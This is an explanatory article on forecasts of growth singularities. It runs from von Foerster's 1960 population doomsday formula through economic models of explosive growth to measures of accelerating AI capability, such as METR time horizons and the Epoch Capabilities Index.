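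Near its final date, the formula gives impossible populations. It predicts 179 billion people a year before that date, and one person for every square metre of land about eleven hours before it. Its growth rate becomes biologically impossible much earlier. The highest national birth rates on record are between five and six births a year for every hundred people, so even if nobody died, a population could hardly grow faster than that. The formula passes that limit around 2010, as the researchers could have worked out in 1960.

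### The anniversary in November 2026

According to MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the paper caused a sensation, and newspapers and magazines around the world discussed it. Time magazine explained that the calculation assumed no large-scale disaster, a cooperative world society and an unlimited supply of food. The paper's subtitle also makes the date conditional, stating that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two millennia.

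Much of the comment in November 2026 was about whether the authors had meant the forecast seriously. MacEachern doubted that they really expected humanity to end on that date, and thought the theatrical presentation made a mathematical paper memorable. The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, complains that a new retrospective in *Science* by Javier Birchenall missed the irony. Rocha says the point was that people can regulate themselves, so past data will not predict what they do.

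The paper only partly supports this reading. It ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. But it also says, apparently without irony, that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, and that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

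Cohen objects that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the formula, but the criticism is a little harsh because the paper advocated smaller families and described them as extraordinarily difficult to bring about. It suggested laws and heavy taxes on large families. Some governments did use coercion, most notoriously China's, but birth rates also fell in countries that never tried it. According to Shendruk, the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, which is almost exactly the cut the paper proposed.

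Shendruk also collected about 280 dated predictions of doomsday, going back to the first century, and concluded that they reveal more about the fears of their own time than about the future. Von Foerster's date certainly reflects the worries of 1960. But unlike most of the others, it came from a formula that also gives a prediction for every earlier year, so it can be tested before the date arrives.

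### A peak in 2030 or in the 2080s

The physicist Victor Yakovenko has repeated the exercise with population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that a single hyperbola does not fit the whole of history:

- Until about 3000 BCE, growth was exponential, with a doubling time of roughly 1,900 years.
- From then until about 1700 it accelerated slowly, along a curve that would reach infinity in the year 3130.
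- From about 1700 to 2000 it followed a much faster hyperbola, with an end date of 2030.
- Since 2000 it has bent away from that hyperbola, towards a peak.

To show the hyperbola, he plots one divided by the population. This turns a hyperbola into a straight line that slopes down to zero at the end date. Recent data curve away from the line before that date.

This result weakens the claim about Elizabeth I. Fitting the curve to modern estimates for the years before 1700 puts doomsday in 3130, eleven centuries later than the date forecast in 1960. The predicted date settled near 2026 only after the growth had changed.

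Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose almost linearly with population. This correlation is suggestive, but it doesn't establish which caused which, and 1700 is early for coal to have affected the population of the whole world. His exact crossover date, 1693, is where two fitted curves meet, so nothing in particular need have happened that year. The same is true of the break dates that Nagy and colleagues found for information technology. Neither this boundary nor the one at 2000 has much to do with the telegraph.

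The world's population must also have begun to fall behind the hyperbola well before 2000, because Yakovenko's hyperbola gives 8.5 billion people for that year, when there were 6.1 billion. Korotayev puts the departure in the early 1970s, which agrees better with the growth rates than 2000 does.

To turn the singularity into a peak, Yakovenko adds a term that stops the curve from reaching infinity. In the new curve, the population rises to 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. The curve follows the totals since 1700 closely, but its growth rate peaks in 1998 at 1.6 per cent a year, which is three decades late and too low. Its forecast also looks doubtful. The population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and has been growing by about 70 million a year, so it probably passed the predicted maximum around the end of 2025. To fall to 5.8 billion, deaths would have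 to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year for 32 years, starting almost at once. The curve falls this steeply because Yakovenko chose a symmetrical formula, and he did not base that choice on evidence about births or deaths.

In the 2024 revision of its *World Population Prospects*, the United Nations expected the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its demographers estimate births and deaths for each age group in each country rather than extending a curve for the total. Unlike Yakovenko's curve, this method accounts for the fact that a population with many young people keeps growing for decades after families become small, because so many people have yet to become parents.

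The UN's projected population peak may still be too late and too high. The UN expected global fertility to stay above the replacement level, the number of children per woman that keeps a population steady in the long run, until around 2050. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis that concludes fertility has probably fallen below that level already. If so, the population should peak before the 2080s, but a peak in 2030 is very unlikely because there are so many young people.

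### How much warning an end date gives

The 1960 formula fitted two thousand years of data but was useless for forecasting the next sixty-six. A curve's close fit to past data is little evidence about the future when, as here, the curve predicts more doublings to come than occurred in all of recorded history.

The end date was more useful as a warning, which is how Ord and Nagy's group interpret a finite-time singularity. Population growth did change before that date, with the growth rate peaking about sixty years earlier. Yakovenko explains why such a change should come early. On a hyperbola, the time that growth takes is about equal to the time remaining, so three hundred years before the end it is measured in centuries. Once it gets as short as a human lifetime, the pattern should break down, because people need a couple of decades to grow up and have children.

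But the warning gave only a latest possible date for the change and did not specify what the change would be. In 1960, famine or overcrowding seemed at least as likely as smaller families. British warships, whose sizes followed a hyperbola towards the late 1860s, also stopped growing at that pace. Two examples cannot establish a rule, but they show that a curve heading for infinity can end in a slowdown, the outcome that people who calculate a date for the singularity most often leave out.

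Adams's date did not even serve as a warning of this kind, since no measured quantity was on course to become infinite in 1921. His alternative of about 2025 and von Foerster's 2026 happen to be close to the year when several company heads announced that the singularity had begun. This is not evidence for either forecast, because Adams's date depends on counting in years and population had left von Foerster's curve decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

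Yakovenko's argument about lifetimes suggests that a better way to test any technological curve with an end date is to find the slowest step that each doubling requires. For population, that step was raising a new generation. If each doubling of computing power requires new chip factories, growth must fall below the curve when the time left before the end date is about as long as it takes to build one, unless engineers find a way to build them faster or do without them.

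## Checking the claims against economic growth and research output

World population stopped following a hyperbolic curve around 1970, but growth in world output slowed much less because people in most countries kept getting richer. Economists who look for acceleration therefore often study output instead of population. They find that output growth has accelerated greatly over thousands of years. In the United States, usually treated as the example of a country at the technological frontier, they find almost no acceleration since about 1900, even though that period includes the whole history of the electronic computer.

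### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer gave the population hyperbola an economic explanation. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combines Thomas Malthus's view that technology limits how many people the land can feed with the idea that more people means more inventors. The derivation takes four steps:

1. With a fixed amount of land, output is A × P^a, where A is the level of technology and P is population. The exponent a is below 1 because each extra worker leaves less land for the others. Output per person is therefore A/P^(1 − a).
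2. Whenever people have more than they need to live on, the population grows until the surplus is gone. Output per person stays constant, so P grows 1/(1 − a) times as fast as A.
3. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something that improves technology by a given percentage. Technology therefore grows at the rate gP, where g is research productivity per person.
4. Population then grows at the rate kP, where k = g/(1 − a). The solution is P = 1/(k(T − t)), a hyperbola with the end date T.

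Kremer tested this on 37 population estimates going back a million years. Each extra billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual population growth. That makes 1/k about 191 billion, close to the 179 billion in the 1960 doomsday formula, as expected, since both describe much the same history.

A second test uses places that were cut off from each other when the seas rose after the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most land and people, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, followed by Australia and Tasmania, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The order fits the model, but there are only five cases, and larger continents also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could also explain the order.

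Contact between inventors matters in this theory, but the equations do not include the speed of contact. Kremer notes that a country can benefit from foreign inventions even if they take a very long time to arrive. The telegraph could still have raised research productivity, but the model does not estimate that effect separately.

The model also explains why hyperbolic growth ended. Population growth has a maximum rate, so technology eventually outpaces it and incomes rise. Kremer adds that richer families have fewer children, so population growth slows without famine or overcrowding.

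### One curve or several eras

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits world output with a series of exponential eras instead of a hyperbola. It adds together four exponentials, each of which begins as a tiny part of the economy and eventually outgrows the one before.

| Era | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
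| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The four exponentials have an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. They have several more adjustable parameters, but an improvement that large would easily outweigh the BIC penalty if the errors were independent. Hanson finds, however, that the data swing above and below the curve in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so the errors are not independent. The curve for the hunting era rests on only two population estimates, so its steady growth is mostly an assumption.

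This periodisation has no boundary at the telegraph. Hanson tentatively suggests that the industrial era began with a new way of spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists, and notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. If so, communication is central to modern growth, but the process began nearly a century before Morse.

Hanson preferred a version with three eras, in which farming overtakes hunting abruptly and industry overtakes farming gradually. If the next era multiplies the growth rate by as much as the previous ones did, the economy would start doubling every one to three weeks, perhaps within this century. There are too few past transitions to support such a forecast. Hanson's version also implies that the world economy grew by roughly 5 per cent a year from 2000 to 2019. It actually grew by 3.7 per cent a year, doubling over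 the nineteen years.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, David Roodman returned to the hyperbola but added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward into later growth. The paper covers world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In simulations that start in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years.

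Roodman also checked the model by fitting it to the data up to each date and then predicting the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the predicted range, and four observations since 1990 were low. The high and low results come in runs, whereas in a good model they would be scattered at random. This suggests that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern and that recent growth has fallen behind it. Roodman's smooth curve to 2047 implies growth of about 9 per cent a year by 2026, roughly three times the recent rate.

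All these fits rely on very poor early data. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, finds that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concludes that a one-off rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as long-run hyperbolic growth.

A relatively small error in Kremer's population table could change whether growth appears to accelerate. The table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so the doubling time falls from about 1,850 years in the first period to 1,130 in the second. If the true population in the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, the doubling time instead rises from about 1,670 years to 2,030, which means growth slowed.

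The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this in a reply to Garfinkel, but pointed out that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. He also argued that a model with three separate exponentials needs more evidence because it has more parameters to adjust. Both points are fair, but the data can't show whether the enormous rise in growth over the past five centuries continued a much older trend.

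### A century and a half at 2 per cent

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) reports that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. It has doubled roughly every 35 years and is now about twenty times as high as in the 1870s. Because the growth rate has stayed about the same, this is not acceleration in the strict sense.

Kremer estimates that growth in income per person did accelerate during the nineteenth century, from 0.5 per cent a year at the start to 2 per cent at the end. The telegraph, railways and steam power all spread during that acceleration, so the timing can't show which mattered most. But the rate then stayed near 2 per cent while radio, television, computers and the internet arrived. If these technologies belong to one accelerating process, growth in income per person has not accelerated with it.

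Jones notes that a desk computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, while its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks whether anyone who in 1970 had foreseen the fall in computing prices would also have predicted another half-century of 2 per cent growth. Many people would surely have expected faster growth.

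The economist Robert Gordon divides the same history into periods and finds that growth was fastest in the middle. These are the annual rates in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016):

| Period | Output per person | Output per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1920–1970 | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 1970–2014 | 1.8% | 1.6% |

The difference is even larger for total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth left over after economists account for additional labour and capital. TFP grew about three times as fast in 1920–1970 as it did afterwards. Gordon attributes the faster growth to electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and other inventions that changed nearly every part of life. He argues that computers mainly changed communication, entertainment and the handling of information, and that they produced only one decade of strong productivity growth,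 from 1994 to 2004.

Any argument from these dates is weakened by the delay between an invention and its economic effects. The first public power stations opened in 1882, but factories got the main benefit in the 1920s, after engineers had redesigned them around electric motors. Computing could have a similar delay. National accounts largely miss the value of free services such as online search, but they also missed much of the value of earlier inventions, including antibiotics and indoor plumbing. Correcting for these omissions would therefore not necessarily make recent growth look faster.

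### Eighteen times as many researchers

Steady growth has required more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that a pay rise isn't counted as an increase in researchers.

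Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law. Transistor density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts this fall in research productivity at 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in farming and medical research. For the economy as a whole, they estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) reports.

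Whether progress has become harder depends on how it is measured. Bloom and colleagues count each doubling as the same amount of progress, although a recent doubling adds far more transistors than an early one. Transistors added per researcher rose more than a hundred-thousandfold over the same period. Counting doublings suits the question of acceleration, which concerns percentage growth, but it doesn't show that today's engineers achieve less than their predecessors in any everyday sense. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists other objections: ideas may be getting cheaper to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or discoveries may have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient.

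Researchers also dispute the last possibility. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They treat a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. If, of 100 later papers, 20 cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its sources, and 70 cite only the sources, the score is (20 − 10)/100, or 0.1. Scores range from 1, when all the later papers cite only the new paper, to −1, when they all cite both it and its sources. The average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010.

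Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that missing data caused most of the fall. A paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, because the data cannot show later papers citing its sources, and older papers are much more likely to have these gaps in their records. Park's team answered that they still find a decline after allowing for this. Reference lists have also got longer, which makes a later paper more likely to cite both a discovery and its sources.

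The index seems too sensitive to record-keeping to settle much. Even Park's team found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed fairly stable while the average fell. The evidence for falling research productivity is much stronger, because the Moore's law figures don't depend on citations.

### When research makes growth explode

Charles Jones's idea equation connects the long acceleration with the steady growth that followed:

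dA/dt = θ × S^λ × A^φ

Here A is technology, S is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the discovery of new technology. It is positive if old ideas help researchers find new ones, and negative if the easy ideas have already been found.

| Value of φ | Constant number of researchers | Researchers increasing at a steady rate n |
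|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Growth slows | Growth settles at λn/(1 − φ) |
| Exactly 1 | Growth is steady | Growth keeps accelerating |
| Above 1 | Technology becomes infinite at a finite date | The same, but sooner |

Kremer rules out values of φ above 1, because growth would then have accelerated much more during the twentieth century. With φ below 1, the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers increases. For most of history, better technology fed more people, who produced more ideas, so growth could accelerate. In the twentieth century, people in rich countries had smaller families, but a larger share of them went into research, which was enough to keep growth steady.

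The value of φ also affects the ancient hyperbola. Kremer estimated it at 0.4, but more recent work based on Bloom and colleagues' figures uses −2, with λ equal to 1. With those values, and with land receiving a third of output as in one of Kremer's examples, his model makes population grow exponentially. If land's share is smaller, growth still accelerates, but less strongly than with Kremer's estimate. This is one reason Garfinkel doubts that the model supports a long hyperbola.

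If machines do the research, and research effort rises in proportion to technology, dA/dt becomes proportional to A^(λ + φ), and growth is explosive if λ + φ is greater than 1. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, the sum is −1, so growth would slow down even with automated researchers. For chips, by contrast, density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by about 7 per cent, so each 1 per cent increase in effort went with an increase of about 5 per cent in density. If λ is 1, that ratio corresponds to φ = 0.8, and the sum is 1.8.

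Automated research could therefore be explosive in one field without being explosive in the whole economy. The calculation for chips assumes that the old relationship continues and that nothing except research effort limits progress, both of which are doubtful. (AI systems that improve AI are a special case of the same equation.)

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that making technology advance ten times faster would eventually require research effort to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4. Because progress takes time to respond, a quick speed-up would require growth of about 100 per cent a year. These rates are far beyond what a human population could supply, though computers might multiply that fast.

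Adding researchers may still produce less progress than expected. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces and combine the results. Standard growth models assume that each doubling of researchers brings the same proportional gain, however many there already are. Economists estimated that gain from human research teams, and their estimates may not apply to millions of machines.

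### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) looks for signs that the economy is approaching this kind of takeoff. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch from one input to another when relative prices change. If the elasticity between computing and everything else is above 1, cheaper computing takes a growing share of spending, and the economy's growth rate moves toward that of computing. If it is below 1, computing's share shrinks as its price falls, and the slower parts of the economy hold back growth.

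Nordhaus tested for seven observable signs of an approaching singularity, such as whether productivity growth is rising and whether income is moving from workers to owners of capital. Five of the tests were negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, as a singularity would require, but so slowly that he estimated it was about a century or more away.

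Newer figures for capital's share give a similar result. In the series that Jones and Tonetti (2026) use for American private business in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the share rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. At that pace it would reach 100 per cent in about 150 years. A straight-line projection would miss a sudden change caused by AI, but the test can be repeated every year.

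### Replacing people with capital

Roodman uses an example to show why automation could restart acceleration. An economy begins with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. If the economy reinvests at the same rate, each input gains four units and triples, from 2 to 6. Output then rises ninefold, to 36. The example requires labour to grow with investment, which stopped happening when richer families began having fewer children. If AI could do people's work, investment could again increase the supply of labour.

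Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also published the best-known case for this outcome, Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, which doubles the world economy in less than three years. He argues that if capital can replace labour, more capital produces more output, which pays for still more capital, and a shortage of workers no longer slows the process.

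That loop alone need not cause explosive growth. Suppose an economy without workers invests 20 per cent of its output, loses 5 per cent of its capital each year to wear and tear, and has capital worth two and a half years of output. It grows by 3 per cent a year. If better technology doubles the output from each unit of capital, growth rises to 11 per cent, and another doubling raises it to 27 per cent. Growth speeds up in this example because the machines keep improving. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not.

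Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine objections in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), including regulation, scarce physical inputs and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They thought explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but did not think high confidence was justified.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the conclusion depends on a knife-edge assumption about returns to capital. If doubling all capital yields slightly less than double the output, growth from accumulation eventually fades. This is a good objection to models that rely on accumulation alone, but it is weaker if technology also improves, because the improvement can make up for slightly diminishing returns. Roodman adds that models often assume steady growth too.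 The economist Robert Solow's standard model, for example, has technology improve at a fixed rate. But in Roodman's own version with natural resources, the growing economy uses up its resources and output collapses, which shows how fragile an explosion can be.

### Weak links

The bottleneck objection doesn't depend on returns to capital. Jones and Tonetti treat production as a set of tasks that are all necessary. Their main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so a huge improvement in one task is a poor substitute for improvement in the others. The table applies their formula to a case in which some tasks become infinitely productive and everything else stays the same.

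| Tasks made infinitely productive | Share of the economy | Gain in output, elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive labour | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

This explains how computing could improve 100-million-fold while incomes kept growing at 2 per cent. The same logic applies to research, since a laboratory that can generate hypotheses instantly still has to wait for its cell cultures to grow. Benjamin Jones (2025) models the speed-up from AI in terms of the share of research tasks it performs, how well it performs them and how much the remaining tasks limit progress.

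Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines take over more tasks. If automation follows the historical pattern of American business, growth rises only to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10 per cent by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Income becomes infinite only if machines can eventually do every task. If even 3 per cent of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks.

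The simulations are from a preliminary draft, and the data behind them are unreliable. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated since 1950. In their main results, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. The fast scenario also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate.

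In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a more dramatic result by linking different fields of research. Better software helps chip designers, for instance, and the extra output pays for more research in both fields. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years of the automation, though the singularity is again a property of the formula.

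Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist, but find that growth can still explode if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. The same is true in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario. The two teams therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how long people will be needed for the last difficult tasks. Past automation suggests a slow process, but it is limited evidence about machines that could learn a new job without engineers redesigning them.

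Forecasts for the next decade are much more modest. Jones and Tonetti cite two from 2024. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected about 0.7 points. Even the higher figure is far below Davidson's 30 per cent threshold. Both forecasts predate the much more capable AI of 2026, so they may well be too low.

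American output per hour grew by roughly 2 to 3 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019. Two years are too few to establish a trend, and productivity often jumps for reasons unrelated to technology. If the faster pace lasted fifty years, it would roughly match the growth Gordon found for 1920–1970.

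## Judging whether AI progress is accelerating

Productivity statistics are a slow way to detect acceleration in AI. Researchers also test AI systems directly, and most of their measures show faster progress since about 2024. How much faster depends on the tasks and scale they choose. It is harder to tell whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, as Good's argument requires.

### How long a task a model can complete

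The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

To find a model's time horizon, METR pays specialists to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length as the average time of those who succeed. The model then tries every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent. It is measured in human working time, not how long a model can work by itself, and models usually finish a task several times faster than a person.

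A 50 per cent chance of success is also an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the doubling times of the record horizon on both sets. The last column shows the newer figures as yearly growth.

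| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks | Growth per year, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The horizon has accelerated in the strict sense on these figures, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The confidence intervals for the doubling time on the original tasks overlap widely, at 162 to 223 days since 2019 and 129 to 211 days since 2023. Changing the tasks but not the models also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR found that an exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did.

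The latest figures don't show the growth rate rising any further. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is far faster than the average since 2019 but no faster than the average since 2024. The horizon's growth therefore looks more like two exponentials, with a change to the faster one around 2024, than like growth at a rate that keeps rising.

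Forecasters still found 2026 surprising. In January the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the record horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November outcome of about a working week, or 40 hours, was near the top of the original range. Progress was faster than Cotra expected but well within what the earlier trends allowed.

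### The trouble with long tasks

The reliability of a time horizon estimate depends on the tasks of about that length, and there are few long ones. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. The model that reached 12 hours in early 2026 had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the best models could do nearly all the tasks in the set.

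Longer tasks solve part of that problem, but a horizon of three months would still not show that a model could do a typical three-month job. METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes a person months involves other people. METR also does not count easily divided work as one long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as separate one-hour tasks.

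Errors in the human times matter less for acceleration than for the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis including the uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If all the times are wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. The slope would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

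METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian dropped that assumption and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

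This strengthens the evidence for acceleration, at least up to the end of 2025. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, a doubling about every six months. Most of that rise was in the easy range. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 320 minutes in November 2025, a doubling in less than four months, even though each doubling had become harder.

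### One index from many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI uses a broader measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a single score for each model based on nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares it to an IQ score and explains the equation behind it:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is a logistic curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. If α is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88 per cent and a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent, so the first is three units more capable. Epoch's software searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once.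 Researchers can then compare an old model with a new one even if no single benchmark suits both.

Epoch AI tested whether the rate of improvement had changed by comparing one straight line through the record scores with two lines joined at a break. The two lines fitted better, with the break in April 2024, when the rate nearly doubled from about 8 points a year to about 15.

Lewis doubts that the two measures that sped up in the same year are independent, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of acceleration. The size of a point on Epoch's index comes from an assumed logistic curve, which has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Designers build new benchmarks to tell the current best models apart. If these newer benchmarks are sensitive to smaller differences in ability, and their real curves don't have the assumed shape, the index could rise faster even if AI progress hasn't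 sped up.

A change in training may also have sped up progress on both measures. In 2024 AI companies began relying much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and works best when a computer can check them. Both measures consist mostly of tasks that a computer can check. Models did get better at such tasks, but their other abilities may have improved less.

Lewis's more basic objection is that AI capability has no natural unit. The index rises in a nearly straight line while the time horizon rises faster and faster, yet both measure much the same models. If each extra hour of horizon represented the same gain in ability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in early 2026, from about five hours to twelve, would be bigger than all earlier AI progress combined, which hardly anyone believes.

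Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of units. Smoothly rescaling the vertical axis can straighten a gradual curve but can't remove a sharp corner. A sudden break in 2024 would therefore be better evidence of a real change than a gradual curve would. But only a few models set records each year, which is probably too little data to tell the two apart.

### Inside one company

The strongest evidence of a more recent speed-up comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be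 surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The baseline begins almost exactly at the break Epoch found in April 2024, so if both findings are right, progress at Anthropic has sped up twice in under three years.

The figure depends mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

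*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone fit a curve with a single jump, at the model called Mythos, and the same slope before and after. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading much less plausible. For telegraph cables and ships, AI Impacts normally accepts a faster trend only after a second jump, and that rule would apply here too.

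Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

### Slower growth in chips, faster growth in ability

Growth in the supply of computing power, by contrast, has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so it now doubles in nine months rather than in under five. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips.

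The capacity of the largest AI data centre has grown faster, also according to Epoch AI. It has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, so companies have been concentrating more of their chips in one place.

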